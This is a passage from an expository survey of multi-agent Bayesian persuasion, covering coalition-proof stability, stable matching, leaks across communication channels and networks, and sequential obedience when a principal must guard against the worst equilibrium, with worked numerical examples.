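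In Shaki and colleagues' model, agents infer nothing from a partner's willingness to deviate. Suppose Ana and Ben get 0 from obeying, the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and only Ben's note reveals the state. A joint deviation gives Ana 3 and Ben −1 in the good state, and Ana −1 and Ben 1 in the bad state. When the state is bad, Ben wants to deviate and Ana expects to gain 1, so the policy counts as unstable. But Ben is willing only in the bad state, so if Ana considered why he had agreed, she would expect to lose 1 and refuse.

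Bloch and Dutta build this reasoning into their definition. Group members update their beliefs on each other's consent, and the group's plan must be unattractive to anyone whose recommendation doesn't fit it. *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria* (Einy and Peleg, 1992) also considers deviations after the recommendations arrive. As Bloch and Dutta describe it, Einy and Peleg's version lets members share recommendations freely, but a deviation counts only if every member gains under every combination of recommendations.

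Finally, some members of a deviating group may abandon the joint deviation. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies players who can talk freely but cannot bind themselves, so any agreement must be self-enforcing. In Moreno and Wooders's version for correlated play, a deviation counts only if no smaller group within it would want to deviate in turn. Mutual defection in the prisoners' dilemma is coalition-proof, because either player would abandon an agreement to cooperate.

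Even under this weaker requirement, an equilibrium may not exist. In one of Bloch and Dutta's games, an equilibrium gives each of two players 2. A correlated equilibrium gives each of them 2.5 on average, but sometimes recommends actions that give each only 1. The players leave the first equilibrium for the second, then return to the first when they receive those recommendations.

### Blocking profiles

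Shaki and colleagues restore a version of the revelation principle by adding a list of objectors to the message. For a public message, this list, the *blocking profile*, covers every possible deviation by up to d agents and identifies each objector by type, recommended action and the action they would switch to. The message is stable if every deviation has at least one objector.

In the example with three actions, every deviation from a1 gives the agents −1, so both object to it, except the joint move in which one agent plays a2 and the other plays a3. The principal then needs only two messages that recommend a1 to both agents. The agent who would play a2 objects to the joint move under one message, and the agent who would play a3 objects under the other.

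A public policy can safely merge messages that have the same recommendations and the same blocking profile. Merging averages the beliefs, as in the argument for representative action vectors, and an agent that objected at each message still objects at the average. The policy therefore needs at most one message for each pair of an action profile and a blocking profile.

The best public policy is again the solution to a linear program, with one inequality per objection. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities, in states 1 and 2, of the message under which the a2 player objects. Let y₁ and y₂ be the same for the a3 player. The inequalities are

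x₁ − 9x₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ − 9y₁ ≥ 0.

Setting x₁ and y₂ to 1 reveals the state and gives the principal its maximum payoff of 1. The values x₁ = y₂ = 0.9 and x₂ = y₁ = 0.1 give the same payoff, so an announcement that is right 90 percent of the time is enough.

#### When agents hold different beliefs

With private notes, agents of the same type who hear the same recommendation may disagree about a deviation. What matters then is whether enough of them are willing to take part. Suppose the app sends five drivers over the bridge, and a deviation needs two of them to switch to the ring road and one to the ferry. The deviation fails if

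- at least four drivers refuse the ring road,
- all five refuse the ferry, or
- at least three refuse both.

*Hall's theorem*, a classic result about assigning people to places, implies that one of these conditions holds whenever the three places cannot be filled. Shaki and colleagues use the theorem to keep the notes short. For each deviation, the principal picks one set of drivers large enough to stop it. Each driver's note lists only the deviations she helps stop and the alternatives she refuses.

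Under a private policy, agents judge each deviation by their joint belief about the state and the action vector. The principal shuffles the roles and notes, as in a lottery policy.

The published conditions for private policies need a correction because they count only the agents who change their actions as part of a deviation. This is harmless when every agent knows the whole list of recommendations. But in the mismatching game, the agreement to play a1 and a2 works because one agent promises to keep playing a1, which its partner could not otherwise count on. If we count only the agents who change, the policy that puts probability 1/3 on each vector seems stable at d = 2, although it fails Shaki and colleagues' own definition of stability.

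The result can probably be restored if a deviation specifies what every member will play, including those who keep their recommended action. After the shuffle, agents of the same type are interchangeable, so one can average over what a partner would otherwise have done, and the inequalities remain linear.

### The cost of allowing larger groups

If d and the numbers of types and actions are fixed, the number of possible deviations stays bounded however many agents there are. This is why Shaki and colleagues can compute the best policies in polynomial time.

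The fixed numbers can still be very large. Suppose there is one type with three actions, and the list gives each action to several agents. With d = 2, there are 27 possible deviations and about 14 million possible blocking profiles. For a public policy, it is enough to name one objector to each deviation, which reduces the number of profiles to 32,768. With d = 3, there are more than 10^23 profiles even with only one objector named per deviation.

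If d is part of the problem's description and can grow with the number of agents, finding the best policy is NP-hard for public, semi-private and private policies alike. The proof uses only one type and four actions, with groups that can include all agents but one. It encodes the problem of choosing k points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. There is one state for each point and one extra state, and the principal wants everybody to stay with the same action. The payoffs create three kinds of temptation:

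- For each point, agents want to deviate if they think its state is more likely than the extra state.
- For each link, a deviation needs two key agents, one for each end. Each agrees if the extra state seems more likely than the state for their end.
- A final deviation attracts agents if the states for all the points together seem more than k times as likely as the extra state.

The agents resist all three only if their beliefs make at least one end of every link exactly as likely as the extra state. At most k points can be that likely. Those points solve the network problem, so the principal can get a positive payoff only if a solution exists.

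### Stable matching

*Persuading Stable Matching* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) applies these ideas to markets that pair agents from two sides, such as passengers with drivers or students with universities. A matching is *stable* if no two agents from opposite sides prefer each other to their assigned partners, so the groups that can deviate are pairs. A stable matching exists for any preferences, so the principal always has a stable policy.

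In their first example, a platform matches two passengers, Ana and Ben, with two drivers, Carla and Dan. (The names are added here for readability.) Traffic is equally likely to be heavy or light, and only the platform knows which. It gets 1 if it matches Ana with Carla, which leaves Ben with Dan, and 0 otherwise. Ben always prefers Dan, and Carla always prefers Ana. The other two have preferences that depend on traffic:

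| Agent and possible partner | Value in heavy traffic | Value in light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ana with Carla | 0 | 0 |
| Ana with Dan | −1 | 2 |
| Dan with Ana | 0 | 0 |
| Dan with Ben | −2 | 1 |

If everyone knows that traffic is heavy, Ana refuses to leave Carla for Dan. If everyone knows that it is light, Dan refuses to leave Ben for Ana. Without information, Ana expects 0.5 from Dan, and Dan expects −0.5 from Ben, so Ana and Dan leave their partners for each other.

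| Common belief that traffic is heavy | Ana prefers | Dan prefers | Stable matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Dan | Ben | Ana with Carla, Ben with Dan |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Dan | Ana | Ana with Dan, Ben with Carla |
| Above 2/3 | Carla | Ana | Ana with Carla, Ben with Dan |

The platform's favourite matching is stable when the agents are sure enough that traffic is heavy or that it is light, but not when they are less certain. If the platform reveals the traffic, it always gets a payoff of 1. If it announces only the matching, its expected payoff is at most 1/2, which it reaches by choosing its favourite with probability 2/3 in heavy traffic and 1/3 in light traffic.

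The general solution is to announce each agent's ranking of possible partners along with the matching. Stability depends only on these rankings, and the beliefs that produce the same rankings form a convex set. The platform can therefore merge any messages that have the same matching and rankings.

Shaki and colleagues also study private messages, but the platform still announces the matching publicly, so the policy is semi-private. They give an example meant to show that such a policy can be strictly better than a public one. The principal's favourite matching is worth 4, and they argue that it is stable only if some agents learn the state while others of the same type do not. With their payoffs, however, a public announcement that is right 70 percent of the time also keeps this matching stable.

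A small change repairs the example. The agents who must not learn the state originally value their partners at −1 in one state and 3 in the other. If these values are −3 and 5 instead, the best public policy yields 3.75, while private notes still yield 4.

The table shows how hard the best policy is to compute. "Fast" again means polynomial time, and "coincidences" are exact relationships between payoffs that small random changes would remove.

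| Case | Public messages | Private messages, public matching |
|---|---|---|
| Few types | Fast | Fast |
| Few states, coincidences possible | NP-hard, even with one state | NP-hard, even with one state |
| Few states, no coincidences | Fast | NP-hard, even with two states |
| Many states, no coincidences | NP-hard | NP-hard |

With few types, the method can handle very large markets, because its running time grows with the number of digits in the number of agents. Whether a matching is stable depends only on which types it pairs, so the method doesn't have to consider every possible number of pairs. With only one state, the principal has nothing to reveal. The difficulty then comes from ties in the agents' rankings, which make it hard to find the stable matching that the principal likes best.

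Shaki and colleagues leave open what happens if matched partners tell each other what they heard, or if the platform tells each agent only who its own partner is.

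## When agents see each other's messages

Members of a board can compare the messages they receive, and so can a platform's passengers and drivers once it has matched them. In the previous section, groups of agents acted together without sharing their messages. Here each agent decides alone, but some also see messages that the principal sent to others. This can eliminate the principal's gain from private recommendations or leave that gain unchanged.

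### The direction of the leak

In the earlier example, the product is good half the time. Ana adopts it if she believes it is good with probability at least 0.6, and Ben adopts it if he believes this with probability at least 0.75. The best private policy yields 1.5 adopters on average, and the best public one yields 1.333. Under the private policy, Ana hears "adopt" whenever Ben does, and when the product is bad she sometimes hears it when Ben does not.

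Suppose Ben can also read Ana's message. When both messages recommend adoption, he learns nothing new from hers. When only hers does, he learns that the product is bad, but he was going to refuse anyway. The principal still gets 1.5.

Now suppose that Ana can read Ben's message instead. When only she is told "adopt", she knows that the product is bad and refuses, so the average number of adopters falls to 1.333. No other policy does better. If Ben's message leaves him with a belief p below 0.75, he refuses, and the principal can persuade Ana to adopt with probability at most p ÷ 0.6. If p is at least 0.75, there are at most two adopters. In both cases the expected number of adopters is at most 2p ÷ 0.75. Since p must average 0.5, the overall average is at most 2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 1.333.

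### Channels and dominating pairs

In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen, Xu and Zabarnyi describe leaks with a table of who observes which channel. A channel could be a newspaper, a mailing list or a phone line. With one channel that everybody sees, every policy is public. If each agent has a channel of its own, the principal can communicate privately. Most real tables lie somewhere in between, like this one:

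| Agent | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | sees | sees | – |
| Ben | – | sees | sees |
| Carla | sees | – | sees |

One agent *dominates* another if it sees every channel that the other sees. Two agents who see the same channels dominate each other. In the table above, no agent dominates another, although every two agents share a channel.

By the main theorem, a table X is at least as good for the principal as a table Y, whatever the prior and the payoffs, exactly when every dominating pair in X is also a dominating pair in Y. So the amount of overlap does not matter in itself. If a table has no dominating pairs, the principal can do everything it could with fully private messages.

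The example with Ana and Ben proves one direction. If Ana dominates Ben in X but not in Y, the principal gets 1.333 under X and can get 1.5 under Y, so X is not always at least as good as Y. The other direction is more surprising because it means the principal can hide a message on a channel that other people are reading.

The theorem allows for externalities, but it assumes that the principal knows the table and that the agents' behaviour depends only on their beliefs, not on the wording that led to them.

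### Splitting a message into random shares

*Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) gives an example in which the chief executive of a non-profit wants its three-member board to hire a candidate who is good with probability 1/3. Hiring requires two yes votes. The members vote sincerely, and each votes yes if she thinks the candidate is good with probability at least 1/2. With private messages, the executive recommends yes to everyone if the candidate is good. If the candidate is bad, the executive recommends yes to two randomly chosen members with probability 3/4. The board then hires with probability 5/6, compared with 2/3 under a public policy.

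Suppose the executive can reach the board only through the three channels in the table. To send Ana her recommendation, the executive tosses a coin and puts the result, 0 or 1, on channel 1. She puts the same digit on channel 2 if the recommendation is yes and the other digit if it is no.

| Ana's recommendation | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
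| No | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| No | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Ana sees both digits and compares them, while Ben sees only the one on channel 2. Ana's recommendation is yes with probability 2/3, and if Ben reads a 1, the probability of a yes is still (2/3 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 2/3. He therefore learns nothing about her recommendation, and neither does Carla, who sees only the digit on channel 1. The executive splits Ben's recommendation between channels 2 and 3 in the same way, and Carla's between channels 1 and 3. Each member then knows only their own recommendation, and the board again hires with probability 5/6.

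Cryptographers call this technique *secret sharing*. Extra computing power doesn't help an eavesdropper, because each share on its own is random noise. In general, the principal sends Ana's message over one of her channels, scrambled with a separate random key for each other agent who reads that channel. It sends each key over a channel that Ana sees but the corresponding agent doesn't. Such a channel exists unless the other agent dominates Ana.

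On a board where Ana and Ben read each other's messages and Carla shares nothing with anyone, there is less overlap than in the table, but Ana and Ben now dominate each other. They always vote alike, so the executive needs both of them, and Kerman and Tenev find that the probability of hiring drops to 2/3.

A one-way leak from Ben to Ana is just as damaging. With these beliefs, Ben votes yes for a bad candidate at most half as often as for a good one. Because Ana knows how Ben will vote, the combination of a no from Ben and a yes from Ana also occurs at most half as often for a bad candidate as for a good one. A candidate succeeds only if Ben votes yes or Ana votes yes after Ben's no, so a bad candidate succeeds at most half as often as a good one, and therefore at most half the time.

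### Four channels for six agents

With four channels, there are six different pairs of channels, so the principal can give each of six agents a different pair.

| Agent | Channels |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 2 |
| Ben | 1 and 3 |
| Carla | 1 and 4 |
| Dan | 2 and 3 |
| Eve | 2 and 4 |
| Finn | 3 and 4 |

Each agent has two channels, and no other agent sees both of them. The principal can therefore split each recommendation into two shares and use four channels instead of six.

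For k agents, the smallest sufficient number of channels is the smallest m for which there are at least k ways to choose ⌊m/2⌋ things out of m, where the brackets mean rounding down. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* proves that fewer never suffice, using Sperner's theorem, which limits how many subsets of m things one can list without any of them containing another. The number of channels needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. Ten channels are enough for 252 agents, and 23 are enough for a million.

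But using fewer channels makes it easier for agents to see each other's recommendations. If Ana gets access to channel 3, she can read Ben's and Dan's recommendations as well as her own. If Ana and Finn pool what they see, they can read everyone's. With six separate channels, they would see only their own two recommendations.

### Obedience when messages spill over

*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* acknowledges that Galperti and Perego had a closely related result first. The published version of their work, *Games with information constraints* (2025), studies a network in which only some agents, the *seeds*, receive outside information, which then travels along every path in the network. In a software firm, for example, a few teams may talk to clients while others rely on those teams' reports.

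Their method accounts for leaks through a version of obedience that fits the linear programs used so far. Each agent must be willing to follow its recommendation when it also knows the recommendations of every agent it dominates. The obedience inequalities keep their earlier form, but each agent now has a separate set for every combination of recommendations it can see. The sums run over all states and all recommendation vectors that contain this combination. These inequalities match the private program's when no agent dominates another and the public program's when every agent dominates all the others. As with public policies, the linear program covers only definite recommendations.

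Galperti and Perego also show that one agent can dominate another without hearing from it. Suppose Ana and Ben are the seeds, both report to Carla, and Ben also reports to Ana. Carla never tells Ana anything, but everything Carla knows came from Ana or Ben, so Ana knows it too.

### Networks of people who talk

More communication can hurt the principal by creating new dominating pairs, but it can also remove such pairs. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives an example with nine clients of a software company. The product is good with prior probability 1/3, a client adopts it if their belief that it is good reaches 1/2, and the company needs five adopters. Linked clients read each other's messages but don't pass them on.

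| Links between clients | Number of links | Probability of reaching five adopters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.933 |
| Four pairs and one single client | 4 | 0.889 |
| One hub linked to all the others | 8 | 0.867 |
| A circle | 9 | 0.933 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 36 | 0.667 |

Clients in a pair always act alike, so the company can get exactly five adopters only by persuading two pairs and the single client. When the product is bad, it can persuade the single client only half the time. Without that client, it has to persuade three pairs, which gives it one more adopter than it needs.

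Five more links turn the pairs into a circle, in which each client reads the messages of two neighbours. Each neighbour also reads a message that the client can't see, so nobody dominates anybody. The company needs only two messages, "adopt" and "don't". If the product is good, the company sends everyone "adopt". If the product is bad, then with probability 0.9 the company picks two adjacent clients at random, sends them "don't" and sends the others "adopt". Four clients then see a "don't" and refuse, and the other five adopt. With the remaining probability of 0.1, everyone gets "don't". Each client therefore sees only "adopt" messages half the time when the product is bad, which is just low enough for those messages to persuade them.

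The extra links therefore hurt the clients. A bad product now reaches five adopters 90 percent of the time, up from 83 percent when the clients talked in pairs.

A hub sees everything, so the company gives up on persuading her. It sends her no information, which also stops her from linking the other eight agents, and then treats those eight as if they were isolated. *Bayesian Persuasion in Networks* develops this idea of cutting the network into parts by never messaging certain agents.

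Adding links can't restore the full private value when the hub already sees everyone's messages, because she will still see them all. But if the hub's group is larger than the number of adopters needed and some clients are outside it, Kerman and colleagues prove that suitable extra links do restore that value. They compare these links to the staff who connect two firms after a merger and to the new contacts that social media platforms suggest.

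A dominating pair does not always lower the principal's probability of success. In another example, the company needs four of eight clients to adopt. One hub is linked to four clients, and a second hub is linked to the other two. The company succeeds with probability at most 11/12. If one of the first hub's contacts is also linked to the second hub, the company can always succeed. When the product is bad, it tosses a coin to decide whether to send "don't" to the second hub alone or to the first hub's other three contacts. Either way, four clients see a "don't" and the other four adopt. The first hub still dominates three clients, but this policy never requires her to refuse less often than they do.

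#### How far a message travels

Ozan Candogan's *On Information Design with Spillovers* (2020) covers hierarchies and several rules for how far messages leak. Zabarnyi points out that the rule matters a great deal because it affects which agents dominate others. Suppose that Carla reports to Ben and Ben to Ana. If messages travel all the way up, Ana dominates both Ben and Carla, and Ben dominates Carla. If each message travels only one step, Ana sees her own message and Ben's but not Carla's, so she dominates nobody, while Ben still dominates Carla.

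Candogan's later *Persuasion in Networks* studies a different kind of link between agents. The principal communicates publicly, and an action is more attractive to an agent when the agent's neighbours also take it. Agents can be linked in this way without seeing each other's messages, and vice versa.

Overlapping channels can also make the best policy harder to compute than it is at either extreme. Suppose there are two states and several committees, and each committee is worth a fixed amount to the principal if enough of its members act. The best public policy and the best private policy both take polynomial time to find, but *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard for channel tables in general.

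### Agents who choose what to pass on

So far, messages have leaked automatically. *Organized Information Transmission* (Taneva and Mathevet, 2022) studies chains in which the principal informs only the agent at the top, who decides what to tell the next one, and so on down. Each agent must be willing both to take its own recommended action and to pass on the right instructions. It must not gain by replacing those instructions with any others that the policy sometimes sends.

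This can rule out even a simple public policy. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together. Each gets 3 if they meet at her own favourite place, 2 if they meet at the other's favourite, and 0 if they don't meet. A public coin toss between the two places gives each of them 2.5 on average. But if only the first person sees the coin and has to report the result, she will always report her own favourite. The only definite plans that remain possible are to go to the same place every time.

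In the product example, the chain should start with Ben. The principal gives him both recommendations, and he passes Ana's on to her. Her choice doesn't affect him, so he has no reason to lie. If he lost something whenever she adopted a bad product, he would tell her not to adopt, and the private policy would fail.

Taneva and Mathevet prove that, for a wide class of objectives, a chain can do as well as any private policy if each agent has two actions and payoffs are supermodular in everyone's actions and the state. Roughly, this means that acting becomes more attractive when others act and when the state is better. They also study single meetings, where the principal informs one group together and tells everyone else nothing. When agents like to act together, meetings can also match the best private policy, even in cases where a fully public announcement can't.

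Zhang's *Persuasion in Networks* (2024) assumes that people forward a message only if it convinced them, and compares public signals with signals sent only to a few well-chosen people. In this model, a principal that wants to convince as many people as possible does better with public signals, unless the sceptics have sufficiently more connections than everyone else.

### Leaks that the principal cannot predict

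A principal often doesn't know which message will leak. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) shows how much this can hurt the principal, using an example with one seller and three buyers. The first buyer will buy even if the seller recommends the product every time it is bad, the second if the seller recommends it at most half of those times, and the third if the seller recommends it at most one in a thousand of those times. The seller earns the number of sales minus half its square root.

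The seller's best private policy recommends a good product to everyone. When the product is bad, the seller earns about 0.9 on average, almost all of it from the first two buyers. The third buyer nearly always hears "don't buy", which she never hears about a good product. If she posts her message online, the other two nearly always learn that the product is bad, and the seller's average earnings from a bad product fall to 0.002.

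The seller can protect itself by sometimes saying "don't buy" when the product is good. If it tosses a separate coin for each buyer in the good state and makes all its recommendations a quarter as often in the bad state, the buyers still obey after any single leak. The seller then earns 0.22 from a bad product. The same idea explains the earlier result that Zabarnyi's principal succeeds 5/6 of the time when a supervisor sees both subordinates' messages. The principal gives the two subordinates different advice in two-thirds of cases in each state, so the supervisor can't tell from the disagreement that the state is bad.

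These earnings don't include the seller's loss when the product is good, where average earnings fall from 2.13 to 0.94. Even if the third buyer always leaks, the protected policy beats the original one only if the product is good less than about 16 percent of the time. Haghtalab and colleagues address this loss by comparing the protected policy with full disclosure, which earns 2.13 when the product is good.

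A cheaper defence is to give the third buyer no information. The seller loses her as a customer but still earns about 0.9 from a bad product. If she would be certain to leak any message she received, the seller earns more this way than under the original policy whenever the probability of a good product is below about 52 percent.

For larger groups, Haghtalab and colleagues study how much payoff the principal loses by keeping every agent obedient when each may see any k of the other messages. If the principal's payoff is submodular, the best payoff from private messages can shrink by a factor of order k. If it is supermodular, that factor can double with each extra leak until it is of the order of the number of agents. In the worst cases, private messages become no better than public ones after a number of leaks that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Random leaks usually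 do less harm because many reveal nothing important.

### An audit for leaks

A principal can use these results to check a private policy before adopting it.

1. *List who sees what.* Make a table with a row for each agent and a column for each channel. Include forwarded messages, shared inboxes and reports to a supervisor, and note whether they travel one step or further.
2. *Find the dominating pairs.* Look for rows that contain all the entries of another row. An organisation chart is not enough, since Ana can dominate Carla without ever hearing from her.
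3. *Test the planned recommendations.* For each dominating agent, go through the combinations of recommendations it could see and check that it would still obey after each one.
4. *Change the plan or the channels if the test fails.* The principal can solve the linear program again with the extra inequalities, stop informing the agent who sees too much, or add a channel that the dominating agent doesn't see.

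The third step can show that a policy is safe even when it looks vulnerable to agents seeing each other's messages. In the earlier example with a hundred investors, the principal informs only one of them. That investor can safely read everyone else's messages, because they contain no information, but the gain from secrecy disappears if the others can read hers.

In the mismatching game, by contrast, the best private policy fails if either agent sees the other's message. The principal can then get at most 1/4, which is also the most it can get with public recommendations.

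If the principal is unsure which of two tables is right, and one contains all the dominating pairs of the other, it should test the recommendations against the table with more pairs. Each inequality for the table with fewer pairs is a sum of inequalities for the table with more, so recommendations that satisfy the second set of inequalities also satisfy the first.

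## When the principal cannot choose the equilibrium

A policy that satisfies obedience may also have another equilibrium, in which agents disobey because they expect each other to. Until now, the principal could avoid this by choosing the equilibrium. A more cautious principal judges each policy by its worst equilibrium, an approach that Bergemann and Morris call *maxmin* information design.

This caution can be reasonable. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, mention agents who stick to what they did in the past until it becomes indefensible. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, consider a regulator who wants to prevent a bank run and can't count on investors to help.

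### Guaranteeing investment

Ana and Ben each decide whether to invest. The state is good with probability 0.3. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays the following:

| State | Other invests | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2 |
| Bad | 1 | −2 |

The principal wants both agents to invest. If it could choose the equilibrium, it could stay silent, because an agent who expects the other to invest gains 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 on average by investing too. But an agent who expects the other to stay out would lose 0.8 on average by investing, so both staying out is also an equilibrium.

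Suppose a public signal leaves both agents believing that the state is good with probability p. Investing alone then gives an expected payoff of 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. Otherwise, both may stay out. The principal can raise the belief to just above 1/2 with probability just under 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so a public signal can guarantee joint investment with that probability.

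Private messages can guarantee it with probability 1. The principal tells Ben nothing and sends Ana either "green" or "amber". She gets "green" whenever the state is good and 40 percent of the time when it is bad.

1. When Ana sees green, she believes that the state is good with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.58 = 0.517. She invests whatever Ben does.
2. Ben can work this out. Even if Ana stays out on amber, investing gives him 0.3 × 2 + 0.28 × 1 − 0.42 × 2 = 0.04 on average, so he invests.
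3. When Ana sees amber, she knows that the state is bad. She also knows that Ben will invest, so she gets 1 by investing too.

No other equilibrium exists. The agents also benefit, since each gets 1.3 on average, compared with about 0.9 in the worst equilibrium under the best public signal.

Ben must not see Ana's message. If he did, both would know after an amber message that the state was bad, and both might stay out. The guarantee would then fall to 0.58, slightly below what a public signal achieves.

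These agents prefer to act together. In the earlier investment game, the principal had no reason for secrecy with firms of this kind, but there the principal chose the equilibrium. When the agents instead play the worst equilibrium for the principal, secrecy helps because it lets one agent's confidence support the other's.

### Why recommendations no longer suffice

Ana invests after either message, so the revelation principle would replace both messages with the recommendation "invest". She would then learn nothing, and it would again be an equilibrium for both agents to stay out.

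The relabelling argument shows only that Ana is still willing to invest if Ben does, and relabelling doesn't preserve her reasons for investing. On green she invests without relying on Ben, which gives him a reason to invest, and on amber she relies on him. If the principal merges the two messages, neither has a reason to invest without expecting the other to. Bergemann and Morris note that the revelation principle fails in the same way in mechanism design, the study of how to design rules and incentives, when the designer can't pick the equilibrium.

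### Sequential obedience

Morris and colleagues give a test that doesn't require searching through possible messages. It covers games in which each agent either acts or doesn't, and acting never becomes less attractive when others act.

Imagine that the principal asks agents to act one after another, in a random order that may depend on the state. The agents know the probabilities of the orders but not their own place. *Sequential obedience* requires that each agent gain on average from acting if only the agents ahead of it act. For agent i, the condition is

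Σ μ(ω) · π(o | ω) · dᵢ(o, ω) ≥ 0,

where π(o | ω) is the probability of order o in state ω, and dᵢ(o, ω) is the agent's gain from acting when only those ahead of it in o do so. The sum runs over all states and all orders that include the agent. The strict version replaces ≥ with >.

In the example, a coin toss can decide whether Ana or Ben comes first. In the good state, investing pays 2 in either place, which contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. In the bad state, it pays −2 in first place and 1 in second, or −0.5 on average, which contributes 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35. The sum is 0.25, so the test succeeds.

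The theorem also has other conditions. All of them hold for the outcome in which both agents always invest:

- *Dominance state.* In some state, acting is best whatever the others do. This is true of the good state, where investing pays 2 even for a lone investor.
- *Consistency.* The outcome must respect the prior. Both agents invest with total probability 0.3 in the good state and 0.7 in the bad state.
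- *Obedience.* An agent gains 1.3 on average by investing when the other does. Nobody is told to stay out, so there is nothing else to check.
- *Strict sequential obedience.* The sum of 0.25 is above zero for both agents.
- *Grain of dominance.* Everybody acts with positive probability in the dominance state. Here that probability is 0.3.

Because the strict version holds, the principal can guarantee joint investment with probability exactly 1. When only the weak version holds, the principal can generally come as close as it likes to the outcome but may not reach it.

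Any policy whose worst equilibrium has agents acting must pass the test. Suppose nobody acts at first, and agents switch to acting one at a time whenever a message makes switching strictly better for them. This process ends at the worst equilibrium. Each agent gains when it switches, with only earlier switchers acting, so it also gains on average over all its messages. The order of switching therefore satisfies sequential obedience.

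#### Three standards of persuasion

With two identical agents, sequential obedience requires acting to be worthwhile for an agent who thinks the other is equally likely to act or not. Game theorists call such an action *risk dominant*. This condition is stricter than the one the principal must meet when it can choose the equilibrium, but weaker than the one it must meet when it makes public recommendations and expects the worst equilibrium.

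| Equilibrium and messages | Chance of the other investing at which investing must pay | Belief in the good state this takes | Joint investment at prior 0.3 | Joint investment at prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal chooses the equilibrium | 1 | Any | 1 | 1 |
| Worst equilibrium, private messages | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst equilibrium, public signal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The principal can approach the values below 1 but not reach them. At a prior of 0.1, the principal first publicly announces a bad state about half the time. When it makes no such announcement, the belief rises to just above 0.2. It then uses private messages.

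### From an order to a message scheme

Morris and colleagues turn the random order into messages by giving each agent a number. A version for Ana and Ben needs only coins.

1. If the state is good, then with probability 2/3 the principal sends both agents the number 1 and stops.
2. Otherwise, it tosses a coin until it lands heads and counts the tails. Call the count m.
3. It tosses another coin to choose who goes first. That agent gets the number m + 1 and the other gets m + 2.

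An agent who sees 1 believes that the state is good with probability 0.225 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5625, so it invests whatever the other does. An agent who sees 2 believes that the state is good with probability only 1/8, but thinks that the other has a lower number with probability 2/3. If only lower numbers invest, investing gives it

1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2) = 0.25,

so it invests too. The calculation is the same for 3, 4 and every higher number, so everybody invests.

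Because higher numbers are rarer, an agent thinks the other is more likely to be ahead. In the general proof, the probabilities fall very slowly, so an agent's number reveals almost nothing about its place in the order. The first step is also made rare. The method goes back to Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 "electronic mail game", in which two players exchange automatic confirmations and never quite reach common knowledge.

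The scheme with green and amber is simpler, but it works only if the prior is above 2/7, or about 0.286. The principal can extend the chain by giving Ben two messages as well, which lowers the threshold to 0.235, and then giving Ana a third, which lowers it to 0.216. The principal needs ever longer chains to get arbitrarily close to the theoretical limit of 0.2. Morris and colleagues leave open how few messages are enough in general.

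Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, had already solved a worst-case investment game with two identical players and two states. Under their optimal policy, either both players invest or neither does, and the policy uses far fewer messages than the general scheme would. They found it with their two-step method, which also applies when the principal expects the worst equilibrium. Morris and colleagues add that this policy makes joint investment as frequent as possible while keeping it risk dominant.

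Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that with a very large number of identical agents, the principal can achieve the best worst-case outcome without artificial numbers. It can use a simple *global game*, in which each agent gets its own noisy reading of the state.

### When the agents differ

Morris and colleagues use an example with two firms to illustrate what the principal loses. Investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. Each investing firm earns 3 if the other also invests and another 9 if the state is good. Good and bad states are equally likely, and the principal wants as many investments as possible.

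If the principal chooses the equilibrium, it always tells the cheaper firm to invest. It tells the other firm to invest whenever the state is good and 80 percent of the time when the state is bad. This gives 1.9 investments on average. But the same policy has an equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests, so its worst-case value is zero.

The principal can find the policy with the best worst-case outcome by adding up the firms' gains as they switch to investing one after the other. In the good state, the lower-cost firm gains 2 if it switches first, and the other firm then gains 4. In the opposite order, the other firm gains 1 and the lower-cost firm then gains 5. The total is 6 in either order, and in the bad state it is −12 in either order. Games in which the order doesn't affect this total have a *potential*. If the agents are also similar enough, the principal can guarantee joint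 action, or come arbitrarily close, exactly when the total, averaged over the occasions when they act, is not negative.

With private signals, the principal can get both firms to invest whenever the state is good, which has probability 0.5, and also in some bad-state cases with total probability just under 0.25. This gives an average of almost 1.5 investments. With a public signal, the firm with the lower investment cost must be willing to invest alone, which requires it to believe that the state is good with probability above 7/9. The principal can then guarantee an average of just under 1.29 investments.

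The firms now always act together, although their costs differ and the principal doesn't value coordination for its own sake. Each firm's investment makes the other's more attractive, so joint investment is the easiest way to satisfy sequential obedience.

In the example with Ana and Ben, the totals are 4 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. The average is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so this test also shows that the principal can guarantee investment.

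### Rank uncertainty

The same reasoning applies when agents are unsure about each other's pay. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021), a firm offers its workers bonuses that it pays only if a joint project succeeds. The firm wants everybody to work in every equilibrium, at the lowest cost. This goes beyond persuasion because the firm controls payments as well as information.

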